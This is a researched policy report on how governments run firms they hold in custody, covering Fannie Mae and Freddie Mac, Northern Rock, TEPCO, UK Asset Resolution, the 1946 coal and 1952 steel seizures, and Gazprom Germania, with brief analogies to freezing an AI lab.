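Jim Parrott, a housing adviser in the Obama White House, had predicted something like this in January, arguing that the purchases would lower mortgage costs only as long as investors expected the extra demand to continue. The price rose on a promise of $200 billion in purchases, and when the companies bought much less, investors had little reason to keep paying it. Spreads might have widened even more without the purchases, but no one has a good estimate of that.

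### Does this kind of buying ever work?

Older research disagrees about whether the companies' purchases affect mortgage rates. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Another Fed Study Discounts GSE Portfolio Effect* (2006) describes work by three Federal Reserve economists, Andreas Lehnert, Wayne Passmore and Shane Sherlund. They found that the companies' monthly purchases had essentially no effect on mortgage spreads, in the short or long run.

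This is difficult to measure from ordinary purchases because a profit-seeking company buys when spreads are wide and bonds are cheap. Heavy buying then coincides with wide spreads even if it helps to narrow them. Fieldhouse, Mertens and Ravn (2018), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Government Asset Purchases*, tried to get around this problem by searching decades of policy history from before the 2008 crisis. They identified changes in rules and laws that made federal housing agencies buy more or fewer mortgages for reasons unrelated to the economy or the credit markets. When such a change increased purchases, mortgage rates fell, and lending and home building rose.

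This is better evidence that buying can work, and it fits the reaction in January 2026. But Fieldhouse and colleagues studied lasting policy changes that investors could rely on, rather than a target the companies seemed in no hurry to meet.

Lower rates also don't necessarily make homes affordable. If the number of homes stays the same, cheaper loans let buyers bid more and sellers ask for more. Wealth Professional's *Trump's US$200 billion mortgage play tries to buy cheaper loans* cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the country needs about four million more homes. Trump was also not sure he wanted prices to fall. At a cabinet meeting in late January, he said he would not "destroy the value" of existing owners' homes to help new buyers.

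### Did the companies follow the order?

The order used Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for policy, since its stated purpose was to cut the cost of owning a home. Also, a buyer acting in its own interest would not have announced $200 billion of purchases in advance, because the announcement raises the price it has to pay.

But some of the buying made commercial sense. The companies' portfolios had grown by $93 billion between May and December 2025, before Trump's post. Analysts at Keefe, Bruyette & Woods attributed much of the narrowing in spreads late that year to this growth (National Mortgage News, *GSE retained portfolio growth leads to narrower spreads*). Researchers at the Urban Institute warned that if the companies were allowed to buy freely, they would have "every incentive to swell their balance sheets" whenever markets were volatile (Ivey, 2026, *GSEs Seen as Ill-Equipped to Prop Up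 MBS Market*).

After January, Fannie and Freddie seem to have acted more like cautious investors than agencies carrying out an order. They bought mortgage bonds during a selloff in March and held back in the summer. Because mortgage bonds did badly over the period, Lawler judged that buying less than Trump had suggested was a good decision for the companies. Nobody has publicly explained who made that decision. The companies may have bought less because managers chose to be careful, because cash was short, or because the White House wasn't paying attention. They still took on more risk, and Lawler found that both were unusually exposed to a rise in interest rates.

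### Does the timing follow elections?

When Trump issued the order, the November 2026 midterm elections were ten months away and polls showed that voters were unhappy about the cost of living. On 18 September, after a trade publication reported that the companies' holdings were shrinking, Pulte posted that they were starting to buy "even more, large quantities". Lawler's figures imply that their holdings fell by almost $12 billion over the four months before September, then grew by about $12 billion in September and $7 billion in October.

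That is what one would expect if the election affected the timing. But wide spreads made bonds cheap that autumn, so an ordinary investor might have bought them too. With one election and no comparable private company, it is impossible to separate the two explanations.

Researchers have more evidence from banking, where state-owned and private firms operate side by side. Dinç (2005), in *Politicians and Banks*, compared the two in emerging markets in the 1990s. In election years, state-owned banks increased their lending relative to private banks by about 11 percent of their loan portfolios. Both faced the same economy, so general conditions in election years are unlikely to explain the difference.

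Sapienza (2004), in *The Effects of Government Ownership on Bank Lending*, examined individual loan contracts in Italy, where political parties controlled appointments at state-owned banks. These banks charged similar or identical firms lower interest rates than private banks did. The discount was larger in areas where the bank's affiliated party was stronger, which is hard to explain as ordinary development policy.

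State control can also help in a slump. When private banks in Brazil cut back after September 2008, the government's banks lent much more. Coleman and Feler (2015), in *Bank Ownership, Lending, and Local Economic Performance during the 2008–2009 Financial Crisis*, found that places with a high share of government banks got more credit and had better employment than those with a low share. They also found that the lending was politically targeted, went to less efficient uses and slowed productivity growth. A government could truthfully have defended the lending by citing only the jobs, even though it also rewarded allies.

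Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac don't choose borrowers one at a time as a bank does, which leaves less room for the favoritism that Sapienza found. They are more open to the election timing that Dinç found, because one instruction can change the price of credit across the country. But their earlier history in custody doesn't show a clear pattern of such timing. Obama's relief plan came a month after he took office, when the next election was far away, and DeMarco refused principal reduction three months before a presidential election. DeMarco's job seemed safer then, though, than a director's is now.

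### Why has the custody lasted 18 years?

The practical obstacle to ending the custody is that it could raise mortgage rates. Investors accept low yields on Fannie Mae's bonds because they trust the government to back the company, and that trust is strongest while the government runs it. If the companies left custody and investors became less sure of that backing, they would want higher yields, and mortgage rates would rise. A rise of 0.25 percentage points would cancel out the largest cut in rates that analysts expected from the $200 billion program.

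Congress could remove most of this risk with a law that explicitly guarantees the bonds, but it has never agreed on one. Trump has promised to keep an "implicit guarantee", meaning the government would step in during a crisis without a legal duty to do so. The Mortgage Bankers Association wants an explicit one, according to The Real Deal (2025). The companies also had an implicit guarantee before 2008. Under that arrangement, shareholders kept the profits in good years and taxpayers paid for the rescue.

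Capital is another problem. During Trump's first term, Calabria tried to prepare the companies for release with a rule that required $283 billion of capital, compared with $23.5 billion under an earlier standard. Critics argued that this was excessive and would raise mortgage rates. According to The Real Deal, the plan failed because Congress would not support it, investors doubted it would work, lawsuits were pending, and Biden's FHFA director opposed privatization. A guest on WBUR was confident that the companies would have left custody by now without the pandemic, but that may be too optimistic, since the pandemic did not cause most of these problems.

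The second attempt began in May 2025, when Trump said he was working on taking the companies public. He intended to keep control of them, and Pulte suggested they could stay in conservatorship even after the sale, according to Real Estate News' *Trump moving to ‘monetize’ Freddie and Fannie, retain control* (2025). Pulte presented the plan as a way to extract value for taxpayers. Critics warned that it could unsettle the mortgage market and make billions for some of Trump's supporters, according to GBH's *Privatizing Fannie Mae is risky* (2026).

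In a sale on those terms, investors would be buying shares in companies that someone else will run for other purposes. The bond order made this problem worse. Mike O'Rourke, an analyst at JonesTrading, argued that if the companies can act as a funding arm for presidential policy, investors should not expect them to return to private hands. The Treasury's claim on the companies' earnings also makes a sale harder, because converting it into common stock could dilute current shareholders by 90 percent or more, according to an estimate by the investor Michael Burry reported by Asianet Newsable.

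The plan lost momentum in 2026. In June Trump gave Pulte the additional job of Director of National Intelligence, and observers doubted he would have time for the sale, which he was responsible for, according to MortgagePoint's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Privatization Effort Faces New Questions* (2026). On 20 October Bessent said he imagined the administration would deal with the companies' ownership "the next year, the year after", as quoted in Mueller's *Trump administration punts on releasing Fannie, Freddie* (2026).

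Two weeks later, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. Shares in both companies fell by more than 20 percent, taking their losses for the year above 60 percent, because investors expected two years of deadlock and closer scrutiny of the administration. Reuters' *Fannie Mae et Freddie Mac s'effondrent* reported that Bill Ackman, whose fund owns just over 10 percent of each company, still thought the matter had to be settled before Trump's term ends. By mid-November, Pascus (2026) was treating the privatization effort as a failure in *How the push to privatization fell apart*.

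None of this proves that presidents keep the companies because they are useful. Trump seems to have wanted a sale, and any president would face the problems with the guarantee. But custody lets an administration influence the price of most American mortgages without a vote in Congress, and Trump planned to sell shares without giving up that influence. Parrott thought that even the bond purchases would be hard to stop, because rates might rise when they ended.

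Bessent's condition for any change of ownership has a similar effect. He insisted that the change must not widen the gap between mortgage rates and Treasury yields. The condition is a sensible protection for home buyers, but no plan for releasing the companies is certain to meet it without a guarantee from Congress. A future administration that wants to keep control can use the same condition to delay the decision again.

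## Have firms put in state hands to shrink or stand idle been started up again?

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept operating throughout their conservatorships, so the arguments were about how they should operate. A freeze, which requires the custodian to do less, has no exact precedent, but two cases come close. Britain nationalized the bank Northern Rock in February 2008 and told it to shrink, then reversed the instruction within a year. Japan took control of the power company TEPCO in 2012, when the reactors at its largest plant stood idle, and TEPCO restarted the first of them in January 2026. In a third case, Britain kept to its plan, running down a huge stock of old mortgages for more than a decade and never using the companies that held them to lend again.

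### Northern Rock's plan to shrink

Northern Rock, Britain's fifth-largest mortgage lender, got more than 70 percent of its money from other banks and investors, who stopped funding it in the summer of 2007. That September, savers learned that the Bank of England was lending to Northern Rock and withdrew £4.6 billion in a few days. The government guaranteed the deposits, spent five months looking for a buyer, and then nationalized the bank. By then the emergency loan exceeded £25 billion.

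As owner, the Treasury chose the chairman and approved the business plan, and the board ran the bank from day to day. The plan that the Treasury approved on 31 March 2008 gave priority to repaying the loan. It had these targets, according to the National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009):

- The bank's assets would fall from £109 billion in 2007 to £51 billion in 2011.
- New mortgage lending would fall from £30 billion in 2007 to around £5 billion a year.
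- Staff numbers would fall from 6,345 to 4,069.
- The bank would repay the emergency loan by about the middle of 2010, then grow modestly until the government could sell it.

A bank can't demand early repayment of a 25-year mortgage from someone who is paying on time, so Northern Rock encouraged customers to leave. Many had fixed rates that lasted only a few years. Lloyds TSB had agreed to offer mortgages to Northern Rock's better customers. If one of them owed £150,000 and moved to Lloyds TSB when the fixed rate ended, Lloyds TSB would pay off the old loan, and Northern Rock could send that money to the Bank of England.

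Northern Rock repaid £11.3 billion in 2008, against a target of £8.3 billion. But only borrowers whom other lenders wanted could move their mortgages, so the bank was losing its best customers. By the end of the year, its riskiest product, which let people borrow up to 125 percent of a home's value, made up about 30 percent of its mortgages but 75 percent of its repossessions.

Northern Rock also never stopped lending. It made £2.9 billion of new mortgages in 2008, about a tenth of the previous year's total. It could have repaid the public sooner by stopping, but it wanted to keep its credit ratings and its relationships with mortgage brokers, which would matter to a future buyer. The plan therefore preserved much of what the bank would need to expand again.

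### Why the government changed its mind

The financial crisis worsened sharply in the autumn of 2008, and foreign banks and smaller lenders pulled back from the British market. On 19 January 2009 HM Treasury's *Statement on financial intervention to support lending in the economy* (2009) confirmed that Northern Rock was no longer trying to reduce its mortgage book rapidly. Five weeks later the government announced up to £14 billion of new lending by the bank over two years, which it would partly fund by increasing its loan to the bank.

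Alistair Darling, the finance minister, told the BBC, "What I want to do is use Northern Rock to fill that gap", according to the politics.co.uk report *Taxpayers will help fund Northern Rock*. His opponent Greg Hands called the decision a "volte-face". Some critics had blamed the bank's withdrawal for part of the sharp fall in house prices, and the Bank of England had told the Treasury that Northern Rock should not leave the market altogether. Northern Rock's chief executive wrote in its *Annual Report and Accounts 2008* that the bank had slowed repayments "in order to support Government policy".

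The old plan was failing financially as well. It had assumed that house prices would fall by 5 percent in 2008 and then level off, but they fell by 13.5 percent that year. Northern Rock lost £1.4 billion, and the regulator calculated that the bank would need between £4.5 billion and £6 billion of new capital to continue in its existing form. The Treasury therefore had to choose a new plan, whatever its views on mortgage lending.

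The National Audit Office's *The creation and sale of Northern Rock plc* (2012) describes the Treasury's options for the bank. Closing it immediately might have lost taxpayers £5 billion, according to a 2008 estimate. The Treasury could instead sell the deposits and branches to another bank and run down all the mortgages, at an estimated cost of £1.7 billion. Or, for an estimated £1.8 billion, it could split Northern Rock, putting the deposits and the best mortgages into a new bank that would lend, and running down the rest.

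The Treasury thought the £100 million difference was too small to matter, given how uncertain both figures were. It chose the split because a working bank could support the mortgage market, and it accepted more risk to taxpayers for a benefit it could not measure. An owner interested only in the return would have had little reason to do that, so the decision largely meets the test for policy use.

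Northern Rock's managers also wanted the split. They argued that a full wind-down would end any chance of returning the business to profit and would hurt employees and the North East of England, where the bank was based. Staff had a more direct interest too, since the Treasury had promised them payments worth more than £20 million in total if the whole bank returned to private ownership. (It later replaced this with a smaller scheme for the new bank.)

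The Treasury based its estimates on business plans written by the managers, who wanted the bank to grow again and were the only people with detailed knowledge of whether it could. These plans assumed that the new bank would lose only 0.02 percent of its new lending to bad debts. The Treasury's advisers warned that this could be too low, but the Treasury lacked the in-house expertise to challenge the plans properly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later criticized it for failing to do so in 2008 and again in 2009 (Johnstone, 2012, *Treasury too slow to buy up Northern Rock, says PAC*).

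### What the new lending achieved

The split took effect on 1 January 2010. The new bank, Northern Rock plc, received £21 billion of deposits, £10 billion of mortgages, £11 billion of cash and £1.4 billion of new capital from taxpayers. A second company, Northern Rock (Asset Management), could not make new loans and kept the other £54 billion of mortgages, so the restart covered only about a sixth of the old bank's mortgages.

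The government had first hoped for £14 billion of lending in 2009 and 2010. By October 2009 the plan was £15 billion in 2010 and 2011, and the new bank managed £9.1 billion. After repayments by its own borrowers, it added £3.7 billion to the mortgage market, which was 22 percent of all net mortgage lending in Britain over those two years. But borrowers at the other company were still paying off their loans, as this calculation from the National Audit Office's figures shows:

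| Northern Rock's two companies, 2010–2011 | Amount |
|---|---|
| New lending | £9.1 billion |
| Repayments to the new bank | −£5.4 billion |
| Repayments on the mortgages left behind | −£9.3 billion |
| Net effect | −£5.6 billion |

So the two companies together still took more money out of the mortgage market than they put in. The new lending made that gap smaller, but it added to total mortgage lending only if other banks would not have made the same loans. The National Audit Office thought they probably would not have, because Bank of England research suggested that the main problem at the time was a shortage of loans rather than of borrowers.

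The new bank struggled to grow because it competed with larger lenders for the same safe customers. The European Commission, which polices state subsidies, had also limited how much the bank could lend and how attractively it could price its loans. Cash it could not lend earned 0.5 percent at the Bank of England, much less than savers expected on their deposits. The bank lost money in both years, and the Treasury sold it to Virgin Money at the end of 2011. Taxpayers lost about £480 million of the £1.4 billion they had put in, or roughly 5 pence for every pound lent.

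The auditors calculated that selling the deposits and running everything down would have cost about as much as creating a lender, and they considered the decision to create one reasonable. But they criticized the Treasury for never formally reconsidering it during 2009, when lending was already falling behind its targets.

### TEPCO's reactors and the cost of Fukushima

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where three reactors melted down after an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011. It could not pay the compensation it owed and still supply Tokyo with power. In July 2012 a state-backed fund bought ¥1 trillion of new TEPCO shares, which gave it just over half the votes.

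TEPCO also owned Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, on the opposite coast in Niigata prefecture. Its seven reactors can produce about 8.2 gigawatts. The last one still running, No. 6, went offline in March 2012. After the accident Japan shut down its whole fleet, and no reactor could restart until it had passed new safety checks and the local authorities had agreed. The state did not take over TEPCO to keep these reactors off.

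The fund and TEPCO had to write a joint recovery plan for ministers to approve. In the first, in 2012, they assumed that the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa reactors would begin restarting in the financial year from April 2013. When that didn't happen, they moved the date to July 2014 in a new plan that January. They considered dates from 2019 onward in the 2017 plan and used 2022 in the 2021 plan. So the state, as majority owner, was approving budgets that depended on reactors it could not restart by itself.

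A restart saves TEPCO money because it can burn less gas and coal. Reactor No. 6 has an output of 1.36 gigawatts and would produce about 9.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year if it ran 80 percent of the time. If each kilowatt-hour saves ¥10 in fuel, the total saving is about ¥95 billion a year. TEPCO has usually put the gain at around ¥100 billion per reactor in recent years, though it used about half that figure in 2021, when fuel was cheaper.

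Under the later plans, TEPCO had to find about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and for dismantling the Fukushima plant. Each restarted reactor, at ¥100 billion, would cover a fifth of that. The government also intended to pay for around ¥4 trillion of decontamination work by eventually selling its TEPCO shares at a profit, so it stood to gain from a restart through both TEPCO's payments and a higher share price. People who had lost homes or businesses in the accident also had an interest in TEPCO's income, although the state had promised to keep advancing the money for their compensation.

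### Who could still say no

Two institutions outside TEPCO and the ministries could stop a restart. One was the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which Japan set up in September 2012 after the old regulator had proved too close to the industry and to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It approved the designs of reactors 6 and 7 in December 2017, but it then had to approve the construction work and detailed safety rules, and inspect the result.

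The governor of Niigata was the other obstacle. No law expressly requires a governor's consent to a restart, but Japanese utilities and governments treat it as necessary. Hirohiko Izumida refused to discuss a restart until investigators had fully explained the Fukushima accident. His successor, Ryuichi Yoneyama, won the 2016 election as an opponent of an early restart. Hideyo Hanazumi, who replaced him in 2018 with support from the national ruling party, said he would consider residents' views before deciding.

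TEPCO then caused another delay itself. In September 2020 an employee used a colleague's identity card to enter the plant's central control room. Inspectors also found that equipment for detecting intruders had been broken for long periods without adequate replacements. In April 2021 the regulator banned TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which meant it couldn't load the fuel needed to restart a reactor.

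The regulator kept the ban until December 2023, even though Japan faced very high fuel prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Each year of delay cost TEPCO perhaps ¥100 billion per reactor, but the regulator's job was to judge whether the plant was secure, so that cost was no reason to lift the ban.

Governor Hanazumi consented to the restart in November 2025, and the prefectural assembly backed him the next month. A prefectural survey that autumn had found that about 60 percent of residents did not think the conditions for a restart had been met, and the assembly had rejected a petition for a local referendum. The governor's veto protected residents only as long as he chose to use it. TEPCO had offered the prefecture ¥100 billion over ten years.

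### The restart of 2026

TEPCO planned to start No. 6 on 20 January 2026 but waited a day to check a faulty alarm on the control rods, which slow the nuclear reaction. The company still needed the regulator's approval that day before it could withdraw the rods, according to The Japan News' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Nuclear Reactor Restarts after Delay* (2026). Soon after the restart, another alarm forced TEPCO to shut the reactor down until 9 February. A third alarm interrupted trial power generation in March, and TEPCO traced the alarm to a damaged part.

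The regulator made its final checks, and the reactor entered commercial operation on 16 April, about seven weeks late, according to Kyodo News' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO's recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan*. TEPCO plans to run it until an inspection in April 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Plant Restarts Commercial Operations after 14 Yrs*.

By late November 2026, No. 6 was still the only reactor at the plant to have restarted. Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reports that TEPCO had expected No. 7 to follow around 2030, but has delayed it by more than a year because a required anti-terrorism facility is behind schedule. TEPCO may dismantle some of the older reactors. No. 6 makes up about a sixth of the plant's capacity, and its restart is worth about a fifth of what TEPCO needs each year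 for Fukushima.

Spent fuel could limit the plant again. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans*, reported that the plant's cooling pools will be full in about five years and that Japan has no workable plan for permanent disposal. The plant's manager admitted that without a solution, generation "will stall sooner or later".

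### Did state ownership hasten the restart?

One view is that the state pushed for the restart because it owned TEPCO and needed the money. The recovery plans depended on the reactors from the first year, and ministers approved each plan. The state also rescued TEPCO, which might otherwise have gone bankrupt, and a court or new owner might then have sold or abandoned the plant. In March 2024 the industry minister formally asked Hanazumi to agree to a restart.

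On the other view, TEPCO was following national energy policy. The Straits Times' *Japan's TEPCO restarts world's biggest nuclear plant* reports that the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, justified the restart by the need for reliable supply, affordable electricity and low-carbon power. Those reasons would apply to any utility, and ministers had also asked other governors to accept restarts by utilities that the state did not control. The first Japanese reactor to return to service, at Sendai in the south, did so in 2015 under a company with private shareholders. TEPCO's No. 6 was the fifteenth, which is odd if state ownership sped up restarts.

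That comparison makes the first view look a little weaker than it is. Twelve of the fourteen reactors that restarted earlier were a different type from those at Fukushima, and the regulator had cleared that type sooner. The other two were boiling-water reactors, the type TEPCO uses, and they restarted only in late 2024. No. 6 followed about a year later, which is not especially slow for a company that had caused the accident and had a recent record of security failures.

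The second view still seems closer to the truth about the date. The safety review, the security ban and the governor's decision account for most of the delay, and ownership gave the state no direct control over any of them. The restart does not meet the test for policy use either, because it served the company's interest as well as the policy, and a private TEPCO would have wanted the income at least as much. State ownership probably had more effect on whether a restart remained possible, because the state, as owner, paid for more than a decade of maintenance and upgrades at a plant that earned nothing.

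State ownership also removed one possible source of resistance to a restart. Without a stake in TEPCO, the government could have decided the plant's future on energy and safety grounds alone. As majority owner, it would have had to replace the lost income or change the plan for paying for Fukushima if it left the reactors off.

### The mortgages that Britain ran down

In 2010 the government put the mortgages that Northern Rock's new bank did not take under a holding company, UK Asset Resolution. The holding company also received the mortgages of Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, which the government had nationalized in September 2008. Bradford & Bingley's branches and deposits had already gone to Abbey National, which could keep serving the savers. UK Asset Resolution started with a balance sheet of nearly £116 billion and £48.7 billion in government loans, according to S&P Global.

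UK Asset Resolution's job was to collect payments, help borrowers in difficulty and sell loans when it could get a good price. It made no new mortgages. Low interest rates helped borrowers keep paying, and the part of the company that came from Northern Rock made underlying profits of £1 billion in its first two years. In 2019 the company sold £4.9 billion of loans, enough to repay the rest of what the Treasury had lent, as described in UK Government Investments' *UK Asset Resolution announces £4.9 billion sale of NRAM*.

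The last sale came in February 2021. UK Government Investments' *UK Asset Resolution announces return of Bradford & Bingley and NRAM Limited* reports that the American bank Citi bought the remaining loans and the investment firm Davidson Kempner bought the two companies. Hansard's *Tuesday 2nd November 2021* records John Glen, a Treasury minister, telling Parliament that the sale of the companies was completed on 29 October and that the whole deal had raised £5.2 billion.

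UK Asset Resolution (2021) described the taxpayer as "fully repaid" in its annual report. That is true in cash, but the public had to wait for the money and bear risk. At a discount rate of 6 percent, £100 that arrives in ten years is worth about £56 today. At that rate, the National Audit Office estimated in 2012 that the support for Northern Rock as a whole might still cost taxpayers about £2 billion in present value. The wind-down went faster than the 10 to 15 years expected then, so the final cost may have been lower.

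Some borrowers would have benefited if UK Asset Resolution had started lending. Lenders tightened their rules after the crisis, and some people who had kept up their payments could no longer qualify for a mortgage elsewhere. These "mortgage prisoners", as campaigners call them, were stuck on their existing lender's standard rate because that lender had no new deals to offer. The government made buyers of the loans accept certain customer protections, but it did not have UK Asset Resolution resume lending to these borrowers.

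### Why two restarted and one did not

The three cases differ in what had stopped, who wanted it back and who could prevent that:

| | Northern Rock | Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | UK Asset Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the state or regulator held back | Most new mortgage lending | All seven reactors | All new mortgage lending |
| Who would gain from a restart | Borrowers, managers and staff, a government fighting a recession | TEPCO, electricity users, the state as owner | Mainly borrowers who could not switch lender |
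| Who could block it | Financial regulator and European Commission, in practice by setting conditions | Nuclear regulator and, by custom, the governor | The same bodies, but no one asked them to allow new lending |
| Outcome | Reversed within a year | One reactor back after nearly 14 years | Run down and sold after 11 years |

Vetoes mattered in Japan. TEPCO's owner wanted the reactors running from 2013 but waited almost thirteen years, because the regulator and the governor did not answer to TEPCO or depend on its income. At Northern Rock, the Treasury was the owner, the main lender and the ministry responsible for the economy. It could abandon the plan to shrink without passing a law, and nobody had the job of defending that plan. The Treasury decided that there would be new lending, and the outside bodies then changed its size and timing.

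But vetoes don't explain why the British wind-down lasted, because the same Treasury owned UK Asset Resolution and could have changed its instructions too. A more likely reason is that a restart would have been difficult and of little use. UK Asset Resolution's Northern Rock arm had lost its branches, savers and mortgage-processing systems to the new bank, and Bradford & Bingley had given up its own branches and deposits. The company's remaining assets also shrank every month as people paid off their loans. A minister who wanted more mortgage lending had easier ways to get it, including the new Northern Rock bank and the large banks the government had rescued.

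A reactor keeps much of its usefulness if someone maintains it, and TEPCO spent heavily to keep Kashiwazaki-Kariwa ready. The first plan for Northern Rock kept its staff and broker network, partly because a buyer might pay for them later. In both cases the custodian protected the firm's value by preserving its ability to start again, which made a later restart cheaper.

The Japanese vetoes were also limited, because neither the regulator nor the governor had a duty to keep the reactors off permanently. The regulator decided whether the plant was safe and secure, and the governor decided whether Niigata should accept it. Once TEPCO had fixed its security and Hanazumi had agreed, no official was left to argue for keeping No. 6 idle, and TEPCO started it two months later.

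## What do governments do with firms seized for security or supply?

The British and Japanese governments took over Northern Rock and TEPCO mainly because the firms had run out of money. Governments also seize firms because the country depends on what they produce, such as coal, steel, gas or computer chips. These seizures resemble that of a frozen AI lab in one respect, since a government would probably take over a lab for national security reasons. But in the best-known cases, the government stepped in because production was about to stop or leave the country.

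### The coal mines in 1946

The United Mine Workers' contract with the owners of America's soft-coal mines ran out on 31 March 1946, and the miners went on strike. An Interior Department official from that time recalled in the Texas Observer (1978) that electric power and steel were among the industries facing paralysis in April. On 21 May President Truman ordered the Interior Secretary, Julius Krug, to take over the mines.

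Truman's order, *Authorizing the Secretary of the Interior to Take Possession* (Truman Library), directed Krug to operate the mines "in the interest of the war effort", although Japan had surrendered the previous summer. Truman used that wording because his authority came from a wartime law on labor disputes. Roosevelt (1944), in *Executive Order 9478*, and Truman (1945), in *Executive Order 9548*, had already seized other coal mines to keep them working through strikes.

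Krug had to leave the existing managers in charge as far as possible and keep the current terms of employment, but he could negotiate with the union and ask a federal wage board to approve changes to those terms. He also had to return each mine within 60 days after it regained its earlier productive efficiency, which made output the measure of the custody's success.

On 29 May, eight days after the seizure, Krug signed an agreement with the union's leader, John L. Lewis. Two weeks earlier, Lewis and the mine owners had still been arguing about a health and welfare program, and the Russell Sage Foundation's *The miners' case and the public interest* reprints statements from both sides. The Krug-Lewis agreement settled the argument largely in the union's favor. It provided for a federal mine safety code, which followed in July, and for two funds:

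- A welfare and retirement fund received five cents for every ton of coal that the mines produced for use or sale. A mine producing 500,000 tons a year would therefore pay $25,000.
- A medical and hospital fund received money deducted from miners' wages. Its trustees could spend it on care for miners and their dependents, as National History Day's *Krug-Lewis Agreement* describes.

According to a summary on the contract site Law Insider (2016), the agreement included no federal contribution. The government ended the strike with the owners' and miners' money, much as it later used Fannie Mae's money to lower mortgage payments.

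The agreement was supposed to cover only the period of government possession, which lasted thirteen months. The miners also found in that time that the government could be a harder employer than the owners. Lewis demanded new terms in the autumn, and 400,000 miners walked out on 20 November, according to National History Day. A federal court fined him and the union for contempt, and he sent the miners back in December. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions the following March, partly because a law that protected strikers from court orders did not apply when the government was the employer.

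The UMWA again won major concessions on mine safety and welfare in its 1947 contract with the owners. The union's page *Pensions & Retiree Health Care* traces the miners' health and retirement funds to the Krug-Lewis agreement and reports that they still provide pensions and medical care to just under 100,000 people.

Krug's settlement largely meets the test for policy use. A closed mine loses money every day, so the owners might eventually have paid something similar. But they could have held out for a cheaper deal, while Krug had good reason to settle fast because the whole economy needed coal and his department was not paying. The benefits he agreed to long outlasted his time in charge.

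### The steel mills in 1952

Truman tried the same approach during the Korean War, when steelworkers were about to strike. On 8 April 1952 he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer left the companies' presidents in charge of daily operations. But the wartime law behind the coal seizure had expired, so Truman relied on his general powers as president and commander in chief.

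The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute gave him that power, and Congress had rejected such a power when it rewrote the labor laws in 1947. Black also held that a commander in chief may not take private property at home to keep a labor dispute from interrupting production.

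Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action and least when Congress opposes it. When Congress is silent, the extent of that power is uncertain and may depend on events. Jackson put the steel seizure among actions Congress had opposed, because Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes.

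The dissenters argued that troops in Korea needed steel, that Congress had voted for the weapons programs that used it, and that Truman had promised to obey if Congress told him to return the mills. That argument is serious in an emergency lasting a few days, but weaker after eight weeks, because Congress had time to pass a law if it wanted the seizure to continue.

Sawyer never reached an agreement like the Krug-Lewis one, because the Court barred him from changing pay and conditions while the case was pending. After the ruling, the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

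*Youngstown* concerned a president who seized steel mills to keep them running, but the reasoning also applies to seizing a firm to stop its work. A president would need a law authorizing the seizure of an AI lab to freeze it, and Congress could use the same law to set the custodian's duties.

### Gas and military supplies in 2022

Gazprom Germania, the German arm of Russia's state-owned gas company, traded gas, moved it through pipelines and owned large storage sites. In spring 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, Gazprom passed the company to two little-known Russian buyers, who ordered its liquidation. BMWK (2022), Germany's economics ministry, announced that it could not tell who was behind them. Buyers from outside the European Union needed the ministry's approval to acquire critical infrastructure. These two buyers had not received it, so the ministry treated both the sale and the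 liquidation order as invalid for the time being.

On 4 April the ministry made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of energy networks, trustee of the company. The regulator received all the shareholders' voting rights and could replace the managers, give them instructions and block them from disposing of assets. It appointed Egbert Laege to run the company. He faced an urgent shortage of gas at Rehden, the largest gas storage site in western Europe. Reuters' *Germany begins filling western Europe's biggest gas storage site* (2022) reported that Rehden was only 0.6 percent full that May, compared with an average of 36 percent for German storage. Laege had just begun injecting small amounts of gas.

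By mid-August Rehden was 54 percent full (Reuters, *Germany reaches 75% gas stocks target ahead of schedule*, 2022). It can hold about 4 billion cubic meters, so it had gained roughly 2.1 billion in three months. Germany's total gas storage reached 99.19 percent on 1 November, above the legal target of 95 percent (BMWK, 2023).

The trustee was only partly responsible for filling Rehden. Trading Hub Europe, which manages the German gas market, announced on 4 June in *Storage filling by THE* (2022) that it was starting to fill the site itself. A new regulation made the operators of nearly empty storage sites give Trading Hub Europe any space that customers had booked but were not using. The government had changed the rules for every site as well as taking over one owner, and Rehden might have been filled under those rules without a trustee.

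Filling a gas store for the winter can be ordinary business. A trader who buys gas at €100 per megawatt-hour in summer and pays €5 to store it makes money if the winter price is above €105. If traders expect to sell at €95, they leave the store empty, but a government that fears rationing still wants it full. The legal targets applied whether or not storage was profitable, so business and policy are hard to separate at Rehden.

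The trusteeship did not settle who owned the company, and banks and trading partners were leaving because the ownership was unclear, despite a letter from the regulator to reassure them. Russia imposed sanctions on the company in May, and the regulator renamed it Securing Energy for Europe (SEFE) in June. SEFE's subsidiary Wingas had about 20 percent of the German gas market and supplied many municipal utilities, which would have had to find replacement gas at short notice if Wingas had failed.

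The ministry nationalized SEFE on 14 November. It first cut the company's share capital to zero, which removed the Russian shareholder (BMWK, 2022). A new federal holding company then put in €225.6 million of capital and became the sole owner. The law allowed this only if gas supplies would otherwise be in danger, and it entitled the old shareholder to compensation based on the shares' market value. The state also raised its loan to SEFE from €11.8 billion to €13.8 billion, and later converted about €6.3 billion of it into equity. The trusteeship ended on 15 December, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Fiduciary management of SEFE Securing Energy for Europe GmbH*.

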